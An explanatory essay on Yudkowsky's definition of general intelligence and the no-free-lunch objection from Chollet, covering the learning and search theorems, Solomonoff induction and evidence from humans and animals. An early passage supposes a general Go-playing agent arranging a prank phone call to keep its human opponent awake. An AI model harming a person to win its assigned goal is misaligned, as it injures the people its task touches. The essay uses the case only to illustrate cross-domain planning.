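# Yudkowsky's definition of general intelligence and the no-free-lunch objection

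## What Yudkowsky means by general intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines general intelligence as the ability to learn to model many domains and to make plans that work within and across them. Critics, chiefly the AI researcher François Chollet, argue that the no-free-lunch theorems rule out such an ability, because all learning methods perform equally well when averaged evenly over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replies that the theorems average over all possible worlds, while the real world is highly ordered.

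The definition comes from Arbital, a website that Yudkowsky and the programmer Alexei Andreev began building in January 2015. Andreev recounts in *Arbital postmortem* that they wanted a better Wikipedia, with one concept per page and a reading order suited to each reader. Too few people wrote for it, and the project ended in 2017. In February 2025, the team that runs LessWrong, a discussion forum Yudkowsky founded, announced in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* that it had moved the public pages there. The team dates the writing to about 2015–2017 in its reading list, *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*. The definition is now on LessWrong's *General intelligence* page, which does not mention the no-free-lunch theorems. Yudkowsky replies to them on a companion Arbital page and in a December 2017 essay.

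### The definition

Yudkowsky uses "general intelligence" to mean whatever human brains have, and chimpanzee brains lack, that lets people learn such a wide variety of things without instincts for them. Humans share 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees, by his figure, and have brains only three times as large, yet they learn a far greater variety of things. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person who has watched both can think of combining them in a huge dam strengthened from within by honeycomb cells. Nobody is born knowing how to engineer a skyscraper or work out special relativity. Yudkowsky avoids building a theory of the mechanism into the term, because the variety of human achievement needs explaining whichever theory turns out to be right.

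He then offers a slightly more theoretical reading, "general cross-domain learning and consequentialism". Consequentialism here means choosing actions by their predicted consequences, not the ethical doctrine of that name. A domain is any area with its own objects and regularities, such as Go, telephones or human sleep.

His main example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo plans by consequences, picking moves that lead towards a won board, but it considers only legal Go moves. A prank phone call the night before a game would also have improved its chances, by leaving Lee tired. AlphaGo could never have found this plan, because its programmers gave it no model of phones or human psychology and it had no way to learn one. A general agent with the same goal might work out the plan step by step. It could learn that it has a human opponent,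 that the human's play affects the result, that people play worse without sleep, that a ringing phone wakes them, and that some internet services can place calls. It would need all of these facts, since knowledge of phones is useless to an agent that does not know people sleep. The final position in a real match also depends on the computers, the programmers, the prize money, and the car that drove Lee to the venue. An agent could in principle intervene at any of these points, but it can choose well only where it understands the domains that connect its action to the result.

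In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stress that generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play only chess. A variant of AlphaGo's method later broke records in chess, and the same algorithm excelled at Atari video games, but it still could not fetch milk from a shop. This slightly qualifies the phone-call example, since the method behind the program that faced Lee could learn other games, although the program itself could play only Go.

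Yudkowsky and Soares advise judging generality by how much a system can learn rather than how much it knows. They imagine two newcomers to a town. Alice memorizes the route to each shop she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere and could even help lay out the streets of another town. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no mature theory of generality and no way to quantify the range of environments a mind can handle. This gap matters in a dispute about theorems, because a theorem about average performance needs an exact weighting of problems and their definition doesn't supply one.

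### Human-level ability, perfect ability and IQ

People often use "artificial general intelligence" and "human-level AI" as synonyms, because humans are the only known example of general intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks the two may differ. Evolution also equipped humans for specific tasks such as walking, throwing stones and outwitting one another, so a machine without that support might do worse than a person overall and still learn a very wide range of tasks. A machine able to rewrite its own code, on the other hand, might be more general than humans, who have to write programs with brain areas that evolved for seeing and hearing.

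General intelligence also does not mean the ability to solve every problem. Humans learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, though Yudkowsky considers calculus objectively much easier. His extreme example comes from cryptography. A hash function turns any string of characters into a scrambled code of fixed length, and a good one is practically impossible to reverse. Suppose someone picks a long random string, computes its hash, and writes a tiny program that only prints the string. That program can instantly produce the string that has this hash. If the function is secure even against quantum computers, no other mind that fits inside the physical universe can do so, short of inspecting the program or tricking it into revealing the string. Yudkowsky calls his function "SHA-4096", a name he made up to resemble those of real functions such as SHA-256.

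Yudkowsky accepts that no intelligence is perfectly general, since small agents beat superintelligences at some problems. But he calls it a fallacy to conclude that the human lead over chimpanzees is unremarkable, or that there is no reason to expect a sharp jump in generality from an AI. Two imperfectly general minds may still differ widely in how general they are. For a truly general measure, he refers readers to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's "universal intelligence", the ability to do well across all computable environments, meaning all those that a computer program could in principle generate. This is a far stronger notion than his own.

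Yudkowsky distinguishes general intelligence from the IQ factor g, which describes differences among humans. He wants to explain the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The psychologist Charles Spearman found that students' French and English scores had a correlation of 0.67, while a single central score computed from all their tests had a correlation of 0.88 with French. (Yudkowsky reads 0.67 as 67% of the variation. The right figure is the square, about 45%, but his argument doesn't depend on it.) Yudkowsky says someone trying to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay up at all, not look for a "Fly-Q" that predicts which pigeon has the tightest turning radius. He counts g as some evidence for general intelligence, but finds a much stronger hint in the fact that the species that lands probes on Mars also proved Fermat's Last Theorem, although one species is a very small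 sample.

### Shared problems under different surfaces

Yudkowsky's definition depends on a claim about tasks as much as minds. Humans are better than chimpanzees at shipbuilding, smithing, spear-fighting and sword-fighting, and he doubts that humans evolved a separate instinct for each. He infers that the tasks share cognitive subproblems, and that humans became better at those subproblems.

An ancient Greek would have had trouble seeing this, because ships and anvils look nothing alike and a trained spearman still has to learn the sword. Someone who knows about the brain might guess that all these skills involve organizing tactics into nested chunks, perhaps in the cerebral cortex, and correcting movements as they happen, perhaps in the cerebellum. Yudkowsky calls this illustration "hugely oversimplified". His actual hypothesis is that some unknown number of new algorithms, improvements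 to old ones, larger brains and other resources together made humans better at a broad set of subproblems that many tasks have in common.

Yudkowsky's definition therefore does not require a single master algorithm. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) had already described a "complex supersystem of interdependent internally specialized processes". He and Soares similarly compare intelligence to an engine in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have little in common internally, but all turn other kinds of energy into motion. Likewise, they treat intelligence as whatever predicts and steers.

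How general intelligence works still affects what one should expect of AI. In *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* (2022), the pseudonymous LessWrong writer DragonGod asked whether one method works across real-world domains or whether a general mind combines many narrow methods. If one method works across domains, better prediction in one domain carries over to others, and investment in smarter machines yields large gains. If a general mind combines many narrow methods, it must learn each new domain mostly separately, and progress is slower. DragonGod was unsure which view is closer to the truth, and Yudkowsky's definition is compatible with both.

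Yudkowsky also argues that people underestimate how much tasks have in common. Learning about the cortex and the cerebellum makes smithing and seafaring look more alike. When he wrote, nobody knew how to build a machine that learns as many domains as a person does, so he infers that some of the commonalities were still undiscovered. Discovering them would make tasks look even more alike, so he thinks a reasonable person should adjust their view in advance. This argument is convincing only to someone who already accepts that the commonalities exist. Neuroscience could also find specialized machinery where people had assumed a shared mechanism, which would make tasks look less alike. Yudkowsky attributes some of the scepticism to people's habit of comparing humans with each other, but he adds that arguing about psychology yields no data about the world.

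Yudkowsky shows what is at stake with a deliberately naive plan for AI safety, which is to build an AI that knows how to do good things but not bad things. He replies that this is like asking for an AI that can drive blue cars but not red ones. An imaginary opponent, who does not believe in general car-driving ability, objects that the two sets of cars look different, that an engineer who cared only about blue cars would build something specialized for them, and that no red car ever meets exactly the situations that a blue one meets. Yudkowsky accepts the last point. But he argues that a system that can drive any blue car must cope with road conditions that nobody can list beforehand, and that red cars demand the same range of skills. The designer would have to add a special feature to keep the system from driving red cars, and if that feature failed, the system could drive them.

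He then describes the opposite mistake, which is to insist that no program can play tic-tac-toe without an algorithm deep enough to do anything a human can. In fact, programs without general intelligence can play tic-tac-toe, and one has even mastered Go, contrary to some serious predictions.

The disputed cases lie somewhere between the cars and tic-tac-toe. People disagree, for example, about whether an AI could be a superhumanly good engineer and a poor judge of human psychology, and whether an AI that only makes predictions would be hard to turn into one that acts. Each dispute depends on how close a natural design for doing one thing is to a design for doing the other. On the LessWrong page, Yudkowsky treats this as a question of fact and leaves it open. He chose the cars as an obvious example of closely neighbouring domains, and they are not evidence that engineering and psychology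 are neighbours.

### The earlier formula

In October 2008 Yudkowsky proposed a shorter definition of intelligence, "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization means steering the future towards outcomes the agent prefers. The day before, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, he had suggested measuring optimization by ranking the possible outcomes by preference and calculating what fraction of them are at least as good as the one achieved. He expressed the result in bits, one for each halving of the possibilities, so an agent that achieves an outcome in the best 1/1,024 has exerted 10 bits of optimization.

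"Efficient" means doing this with few resources. Natural selection produced both the bee and the beaver, but it took millions of real trials, so Yudkowsky rates it as extremely stupid. "Cross-domain" excludes Deep Blue. If the rules had allowed Kasparov to kick the computer off the table, Deep Blue could not have foreseen or resisted it. The phone call to Lee Sedol illustrates the same point with the human and machine roles reversed.

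Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, looks at 71 definitions that Legg had collected. He complained that those from dictionaries and psychologists were black boxes with human parts inside, while some of the AI researchers' definitions came close to his own. The later Arbital definition still includes working across domains, but it leaves out the accounting of resources and makes learning central.

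Yudkowsky also granted in 2008 that the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a mind that optimizes well in every possible universe, and he said that human ability applies to the less complicated processes of an orderly universe. So he had given up any claim to universal generality nine years before his exchange with Chollet.

### The no-free-lunch objection

According to the objection, a learner does well on some problems only by making assumptions that hurt it on others. If every possible problem counts equally, the gains and losses cancel, and no learner does better overall than any other, or even than blind guessing. On this view, what looks like general intelligence in humans is just a good fit to the problems they happen to face. The LessWrong post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* makes the related point that people would probably be hopeless at predicting the behaviour of a complicated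 computer program picked at random. Hibbard (2008) proved a no-free-lunch result for a finite version of Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence.

If the objection also held against Yudkowsky's weaker notion, it would undermine much of his view. The human advantage over chimpanzees would be one more specialization, like the beaver's. Skill in one domain would be no reason to expect skill in the next, and a safety plan could rely on an engineering AI to remain ignorant of psychology. Yudkowsky also observes on the LessWrong page that people who believe in general intelligence tend to expect larger returns from improving an AI's thinking, because progress on a shared subproblem helps with many tasks. They would no longer have that reason to expect larger returns.

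Some of Yudkowsky's concerns about powerful AI don't depend on there being a deep algorithm of general intelligence. A machine could far outperform people by running orders of magnitude faster and passing information between computers much faster than speech allows. It might also add specialized skills more easily than a human brain can, since brains cannot evolve new cortical areas in the time available.

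## What the theorems prove and what the reply adds

### The theorems for learning and search

David Wolpert, a theorist at the Santa Fe Institute, published the no-free-lunch theorem for learning in 1996. He and William Macready published a companion theorem for search in 1997. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) restates both.

In the learning theorem, a problem is a function f that gives a label to each of a finite number of inputs. A learner sees m inputs with their labels and guesses the others. Let C be its error on the inputs it has not seen. For any two learners A and B, summing over every possible f gives the same result:

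Σ P(C | f, m, A) = Σ P(C | f, m, B)

Learners are scored only on unseen inputs, because otherwise one could score higher by memorizing its examples. The theorem covers ways of scoring that favour no particular guess in advance, such as counting mistakes. With two labels, every learner is right half the time on average.

In the search theorem, f gives a value to each point in a finite space, and an algorithm probes points one by one, looking for the highest value, for example. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, gives the formula, in which v is the list of values found in the first m probes:

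Σ P(v | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(v | f, m, a₂)

Any two algorithms therefore find the same lists of values equally often, so they perform equally well on every measure that depends on those values. Only new points count, since returning to old ones wastes probes. An algorithm that moves towards higher values finds the highest one no faster, on average, than an algorithm that moves towards lower values.

Three coin flips show why. There are eight possible sequences. A rule that predicts the third flip from the first two makes one guess after each of the four openings HH, HT, TH and TT. Each opening has two continuations, and the guess matches one of them, so any such rule is right on exactly four of the eight sequences, whether it repeats the last flip, reverses it or always guesses heads. Toussaint explains in his lecture slides *No Free Lunch* (2024) that learning fails under these conditions because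 the values already seen carry no information about the others.

Now suppose the coin has an unknown bias, and every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. HHH and TTT then have a probability of 1/4 each, and the other six sequences 1/12 each. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next flip a probability of (M+1)/(M+N+2) of being heads, which is 3/4 after two heads. Someone who guesses by this rule is right 2/3 of the time, and someone who guesses against it 1/3 of the time. (After HT or TH the rule gives even odds, so both do equally well there.)

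It is still impossible to search this coin's flips better than at random. Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result…*, proved that the search theorem applies exactly when the values found so far imply the same thing about every unvisited point. After two heads, heads becomes more likely on every remaining flip by the same amount. Knowing this helps someone predict the flips but not choose which one to uncover next.

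### Yudkowsky's reply

Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* reduces most such theorems to the claim that for every universe in which an action gains you $5, there is another in which the same action loses you $5. Yudkowsky replies that this is true across maximum-entropy universes, but we live in a low-entropy one, far more ordered than a universe with its atoms placed at random.

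He compares this with protein folding. Finding the lowest-energy shape of a chain of amino acids is roughly intractable in the worst case, but organisms use proteins that fold reliably. Likewise, no method can decide for every program whether it will halt, yet programmers can choose programs that do. He also concedes that some no-free-lunch theorems do limit what is possible in the real world, and he counts among them the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out perpetual motion. His argument is therefore a reason to check whether a theorem's assumptions hold, not a general reason to ignore such theorems. He also appeals to the fact that human brains already work.

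Chollet had written that the theorem shows "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his own institute. There he ranks four ways of predicting coin flips, from the least general to the most:

- A fixed rule gives heads a probability of 0.73 on every flip. It is the best possible rule if that happens to be the coin's bias.
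- Laplace's rule gets close to 0.73 within a couple of hundred flips, and it can also learn 0.07.
- A human can notice that HTTHTTHTT repeats, where Laplace's rule would only settle on a 1/3 chance of heads.
- Solomonoff induction can learn any sequence that a short enough program generates, given more data than the program is long.

Solomonoff induction depends on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some piece of data. A very short program can print a million ones, but printing the results of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly takes a program about a million bits long. Solomonoff induction uses every program that fits the data so far and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. No computer can carry it out exactly, and Yudkowsky calls it "utterly intractable".

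He says the more general methods are "not all that expensive" even in a maximum-entropy world. Their disadvantage there can be calculated in bits. A forecaster who gave probability p to what then happened loses log₂(1/p) bits, so giving even odds loses 1 bit per flip. The table shows the total loss over 100 flips.

| Heads in 100 flips | Even odds | Fixed 0.73 | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
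| 50 | 100 | 117 | 103 |
| 73 | 100 | 84 | 87 |
| 7 | 100 | 179 | 41 |

To encode 100 flips with 50 heads, Laplace's rule needs about 3 more bits than a model that assumes a fair coin. With 73 heads, it needs about 13 fewer. When half the flips are heads, the excess grows slowly with the number of flips, and is still under 5 bits for a thousand. For Solomonoff induction the excess has a fixed limit, because the fair coin is one of the hypotheses in the mixture. If that hypothesis starts with a share w of the total weight, the mixture never needs more than log₂(1/w) extra bits.

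None of this contradicts the theorem. Every rule still guesses an average of 50 flips wrong across all 2¹⁰⁰ sequences. Measured in bits, Laplace's rule does slightly worse than assigning even odds to every flip, because nearly all of those sequences have close to 50 heads. Yudkowsky's point is that accepting a small loss in worlds where nothing can be learned allows a large gain in worlds where something can.

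Rathmanner and Hutter had already made this reply in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). They offered Solomonoff induction as proof that general learning is possible if the environment has some structure, and they did not have to specify which kind.

### Wolpert's counter

Wolpert agrees that nobody has to believe all problems equally likely. He uses the even average as a tool, and his main result is a formula for any prior:

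performance = Σ P(f) × D(f)

P(f) is the prior probability of problem f, and D(f) is the chance that the algorithm reaches a given score on f. The sum is the inner product of P, which describes the world, and D, which describes the algorithm. An algorithm does well when D(f) is high on the problems where P(f) is high.

Wolpert then points out that an uneven prior, by itself, favours no particular algorithm. If the probabilities in the three-flip coin example are rearranged so that HHT and TTH have 1/4 each and the other six sequences have 1/12 each, someone who follows Laplace's rule is right only 1/3 of the time, and someone who guesses against it is right 2/3 of the time. The new prior has the same entropy as the old one because it uses the same eight probabilities in a different order, so low entropy in the technical sense is not enough for Yudkowsky's reply. Wolpert proved more generally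 that the theorem also holds when one averages evenly over all priors instead of all problems.

Wolpert views simplicity the same way. He thinks researchers who escape the theorem by preferring short programs have just assumed a prior that favors them, which is consistent with the theorem.

One of his examples concerns cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods. A scientist hides part of the data, trains each method on the rest, and keeps the method that best predicts the hidden part. Anti-cross-validation keeps the method that predicts it worst. Averaged over all problems, anti-cross-validation performs as well as cross-validation.

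Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, considers a choice between a method that predicts the more common label in the data and one that predicts the rarer label. If the label is always the same, anti-cross-validation picks the second method and is wrong every time. By the theorem, there must be another prior under which anti-cross-validation beats chance, and Wolpert shows that cross-validation does worse than chance under that same prior. He adds that no scientist would prefer anti-cross-validation. Everyone seems to share a prior that justifies testing ideas on new data, though nobody has managed to write it down.

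Wolpert also objects that the prior behind Laplace's rule treats every frequency of heads as equally likely. Statistical physics successfully treats every pattern as equally likely instead, which puts nearly all the weight on frequencies close to one half. Wolpert was criticizing the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, not Yudkowsky, but his objection applies to the second step of Yudkowsky's ranking. It matters little there, because even if frequencies are close to one half, Laplace's rule loses only about 3 bits in 100, as the table shows.

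Yudkowsky's reply holds up against the rest of the counterargument because he says which way the world is uneven. He claims in the MIRI essay that a million heads make another head more likely, and that induction from past experience still works on the Moon. He assumes this without proof, and he couldn't prove it from data, because two universes can agree on every observation so far and differ on the next. This is David Hume's problem of induction, and arguing that induction will work because it has worked in the past relies on induction again.

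But Chollet also needs the premise that the past is a guide to the future. Without it, a narrow skill would be as useless on new cases as a general one, and an octopus would be no better suited to an octopus's life than anything else. The theorem cannot support the claim that intelligence is specialized and not general, because specialization has no advantage under the theorem's even average either. Once both sides accept that induction works, they disagree about how wide a range of real problems one learner can handle. McDermott argues that the standard general-purpose search algorithms are already specialized to the structured problems people care about. By that standard, Yudkowsky's general intelligence is specialized too, to worlds with regularities.

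### Whether simplicity is enough

The obvious way to make "ordered" precise is low Kolmogorov complexity, and Streeter showed that requiring it is enough to make the search theorem fail. He considered a search problem with 500-byte candidates and 4-byte scores. A full table of scores would take about 2⁴⁰⁰⁵ bits, while real scoring programs fit in tens of megabytes. If we allow only functions whose programs are shorter than some limit, and weight those functions equally, the theorem fails for any limit from a few dozen bytes up to about 10¹²⁰⁵ bits. It also fails under Solomonoff's prior. Streeter cautioned that this shows only that some algorithms beat others on some measure, not that any beats random search.

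The results are better for learning. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) first proved that some learner beats chance under Solomonoff's prior, though they called this result "extremely weak". The proof needs little more than a learner that predicts all ones after seeing only ones.

Their stronger result concerns a learner that picks the simplest function consistent with its examples. Suppose there are n inputs, the learner sees a small fraction θ of them chosen at random, and the true function has complexity K. The learner is then wrong on at most about 2K/(θn) of the remaining inputs. If there are a million inputs, the learner sees a tenth of them, and the function has a complexity of 1,000 bits, this bound is about 2%.

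The learner needs varied examples. Lattimore and Hutter take the sixteen four-digit binary numbers and label each by its first digit. A learner shown only the first eight sees no label but zero, so it predicts zero for the rest and gets every one wrong. If it is shown a random selection instead, it will very probably find the rule. Like Solomonoff induction, their method cannot run on any real computer, but ordinary compression programs can approximate it.

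Search gains much less from assuming that simple functions are more likely. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) proves that a free lunch exists under this assumption, but that the expected number of probes needed to find the maximum still grows in proportion to the size of the space. This is because a simple function can still be hard to search. A needle-in-a-haystack function, for example, is 0 everywhere except at one point. In a space of a million points, about 20 bits are enough to specify that point, but finding it takes about 500,000 probes on average, because each 0 rules out only the point probed. Everitt and colleagues caution that the constant in their bound may be tiny, around 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in one example, so algorithms could still differ enormously in practice.

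Which programs count as short also depends on the programming language, or formally on the choice of universal machine. Yudkowsky notes that this choice has only a bounded effect on how many mistakes Solomonoff induction makes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) confirms this for prediction but shows that the effect is not similarly bounded for agents that act. The paper studies AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which uses a Solomonoff-style prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward.

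They built a "dogmatic" prior that gives a high probability to a world in which any departure from some fixed policy means zero reward forever. As long as the policy earns a reasonably high reward, AIXI never departs from it, so it never gets evidence that departing is safe. In one of their examples, AIXI earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, but it follows a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

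This matters because Yudkowsky's definition includes planning as well as prediction. For true generality, he refers readers to a measure called universal intelligence. Leike and Hutter conclude that this measure is "entirely subjective", because a suitable choice of machine gives almost any computable policy a nearly perfect score. They consider their bad machines unnatural, but nobody had found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine.

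Extra exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true. But Leike and Hutter note that one agent with a guarantee of eventual success has to explore by taking actions it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous. The problem also disappears in some worlds where no mistake is permanent, provided the agent looks far enough ahead. A general planner therefore needs an orderly world and either a reasonable prior or the ability to recover from its experiments.

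### Short programs that no feasible learner can predict

Any predictor that a computer can run has a simple sequence that defeats it. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and always outputting the opposite of its guess. The program is barely longer than the predictor, and the predictor is wrong every time. Each such sequence is designed to defeat one particular predictor, but cryptography supplies sequences that defeat all practical predictors at once.

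A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret seed into a long string of bits. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, describe the standard result that no predictor running in polynomial time can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance. A predictor runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, which is the usual standard for a feasible computation. The result holds if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Modern cryptography also assumes that such functions exist.

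A pseudorandom function does the same for labels. Anyone with the key can compute the label of any input, but a learner without it does no better than chance on a new input, however many labelled examples it has time to study. The random-number generator in Jax, a widely used machine-learning library, works roughly this way, encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key.

Suppose a generator and its seed take up 5,000 bits and produce a million bits of output. Solomonoff induction would make at most about 5,000 mistakes in predicting that output. Any feasible predictor would make about 500,000, as many as it would make on fair coin flips. Measured by program length, this world is highly ordered, and the learner at the top of Yudkowsky's ranking would master it, but that learner needs unlimited computing power.

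This is the most serious gap in the reply. A world can have short laws and still be unlearnable, so Yudkowsky's premise has to be that our world contains regularities a learner with limited time can find. His phrase "low-entropy" does not distinguish this from mere simplicity, though all his examples are regularities such a learner could find, such as an electron's charge staying the same from one measurement to the next. The gap does not make the no-free-lunch objection correct, because the objection still weights all problems equally, which is wrong for our world.

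Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of the difference. They consider only programs that run within a set time, and choose the one that minimizes the sum of its own length and the number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The length of that program is the data's "epiplexity", which measures the structure that a learner with that much time can extract. The remaining bits are the data's time-bounded entropy, which is noise to such a learner.

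A string of alternating zeros and ones has low entropy and low epiplexity. Pseudorandom output, like true noise, has almost the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity, even though its Kolmogorov complexity is small. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a few simple rules, shows the opposite effect. A learner with unlimited time could just run the rules. A learner with limited time does better by learning which shapes emerge and how they move and collide, so it may end up with a longer program than the one that generated the data.

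Proofs about epiplexity are still modest. Finzi and colleagues prove, again assuming one-way functions, that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. This lower bound is far below what they see in some natural data. They also stress that epiplexity measures how much there is to learn, not whether it will help with any particular new task. Yudkowsky's definition requires both that there is much to learn and that learning it helps with new tasks.

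## What humans and animals show about generality

### Chollet's case from observation

In addition to citing the theorem, Chollet argued in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that every intelligent system we know of is highly specialized. Yudkowsky quotes the essay passage by passage in the MIRI reply. Chollet's examples included the AI programs of the time, which played Go or sorted images into 10,000 categories. He also said that an octopus is specialized in being an octopus, and a human in being human.

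Chollet imagines putting a newborn human brain into the body of an octopus on the sea floor. He doubts that the brain would learn to use eight limbs or survive more than a few days, because it has built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head. He adds that children who grow up in the wild, without human culture, do not develop human intelligence and cannot acquire language later. He concludes that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and an upbringing as well as a brain, so improving the brain alone would help as little as speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory.

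This is a better argument than the no-free-lunch theorem. It concerns creatures in our own world, so Yudkowsky can't answer it by saying that our world is orderly.

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "profoundly annoyed" by Chollet's essay and called the theorem trivial. Boaz Barak, who works in the same field, agreed in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017) that people who change history rarely do so by intelligence alone. But he rejected the essay's title and its claim that science advances at a steady, linear pace. Barak thinks it accelerates, because scientists use each advance to make further ones.

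### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky answers the octopus comparison by pointing out that humans can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't. Chollet could object that this took a civilization rather than a single brain, since he argues in his essay that most human intelligence is stored in books, tools and institutions. But octopuses have no civilization. Their brains may not be the only reason, because they also live short and mostly solitary lives. Chimpanzees are a fairer comparison, since they have hands and live in groups, and they haven't built a civilization either.

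Yudkowsky treats it as an open empirical question whether a human brain could learn to control an octopus body. The part of the brain that controls movement might resemble a rule that gives heads a probability of 0.73 forever. Or it might resemble Laplace's rule after seeing 72 heads and 26 tails, which also starts at 0.73 but keeps learning. In that case, strong innate expectations can slow learning without preventing it. If only 7% of later flips are heads, the estimate falls to 0.13 after a thousand flips and to 0.08 after about 6,500.

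He also doubts that the answer matters much, because people don't have to rely on instinctive control. He expects that people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, or could train a program to do it. The robot and the transplanted brain are thought experiments, so only the cars and aeroplanes count as evidence.

Chollet himself calls the evidence on feral children scarce. Yudkowsky compares their development with that of vision. The visual part of the brain develops badly without light, but only because too few children grew up in the dark for evolution to select for brains that could develop there. Children also reliably grew up among other people, so their reasoning could evolve to depend on company. This dependence doesn't show how much of human intelligence is stored in culture, or that the resulting ability is narrow,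 since a child has to hear some language in order to speak but can learn whichever one it hears.

Yudkowsky grants that a general learner needs some experience before it can do anything in particular, but he argues that it doesn't necessarily need much. His main evidence is AlphaGo Zero. People learn Go from recorded games and stronger players, and the original AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, also started from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with none, played against itself, and surpassed all human knowledge of Go in three days. Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between this and harder problems, and he says that humanity also taught itself without an outside teacher.

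AlphaGo Zero refutes the claim that no single system can outdo what a civilization has learned about a problem, but it doesn't show that the same would happen in biology or engineering. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can simulate it perfectly, so the program could gain the experience of millions of games in three days.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that developers can reach any level of skill at a game with enough training data. Even a lookup table could play very well while hardly generalizing, if it stored a good move for a dense sample of situations and always played the move stored for the situation most similar to the current one. OpenAI Five, for example, beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win within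 days. Chollet also noted that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had found no use outside board games, although DeepMind has since adapted AlphaZero's method to discover faster ways of multiplying matrices.

### What the human brain proves

The companion page on Arbital argues more simply that human intelligence works in the real world, so no theorem can rule out an intelligence that works at least that well. Anyone who thinks a no-free-lunch theorem rules out intelligent machines in general has to explain why it doesn't rule out the brain, which is also a physical system.

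The existence of humans proves that human-level generality is possible, but it doesn't show whether anything can be more general. A law can allow something and still limit it, as thermodynamics allows engines but limits their efficiency.

Yudkowsky therefore needs other arguments for minds above the human level. Chollet had observed that people with extremely high IQs do not take over the world or solve every outstanding problem. Yudkowsky replies in the MIRI essay that humans differ too little from one another for this to be strong evidence. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than normal or 10,000 times faster. He also could not have had complex mental machinery that other people lack, because such machinery either spreads to nearly everyone or doesn't evolve. If a new ability needed ten genetic parts, each present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would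 have all ten, and natural selection would barely favour the parts.

Chollet also argued that civilization as a whole, not any individual mind, would create superhuman AI. Yudkowsky cites a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated online, led by four chess masters. He infers that human brains combine inefficiently, so a machine might not need a civilization's worth of computing power to outdo a civilization. One chess match is weak evidence about how well people combine their efforts in science. These replies remove some reasons to think that humans are near an upper limit on intelligence, but they don't show how high that limit is.

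### Chollet's position since 2019

By 2019 Chollet had largely accepted Yudkowsky's point about the theorem. He writes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that the theorem assumes a uniform distribution over problems, which the tasks relevant to our universe do not fit. He now concludes from it that a learner must make assumptions about its data. He regards the assumptions humans are born with as the source of their ability to generalize, not as a limit on it.

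Yudkowsky still calls humans highly specialized, but he now argues this from evidence about our own world. He compares the mind to the body. Human bodies evolved, roughly speaking, for running on the savanna, yet they can climb Everest and play basketball. He calls them general "only in a limited sense" because they are still unfit for almost all of the universe, and he thinks the same of human minds. People are bad at planning more than a few years ahead, and they lack the working memory to multiply ten-digit numbers. They are excellent at packing shapes in two dimensions, much worse in three, and practically helpless in four.

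Chollet's most telling example is the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of points. When there are only a few points on a flat map, people quickly find a nearly perfect route by eye. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a simple rule based on picking the farthest point. The map is just as orderly in both tasks, so the order of the world can't explain the difference. People seem to use perceptual skills that evolved for navigation. They could, however, write a program to find the longest route. Chollet allows that tools and collaboration make people more general, but only incrementally, whereas Yudkowsky fully counts what people can do with tools.

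Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Roughly, a system scores higher on his measure if it reaches a given skill on tasks very different from those it has met before, and lower if it needed more built-in knowledge and experience to do so. He also separates the learner from the skill it produces. With a game-playing neural network, the training procedure is the "intelligent system" and the finished network is only a "skill program". AlphaGo Zero's play therefore shows how good its skill program was, but judging the training procedure would require knowing how much practice it needs on other tasks.

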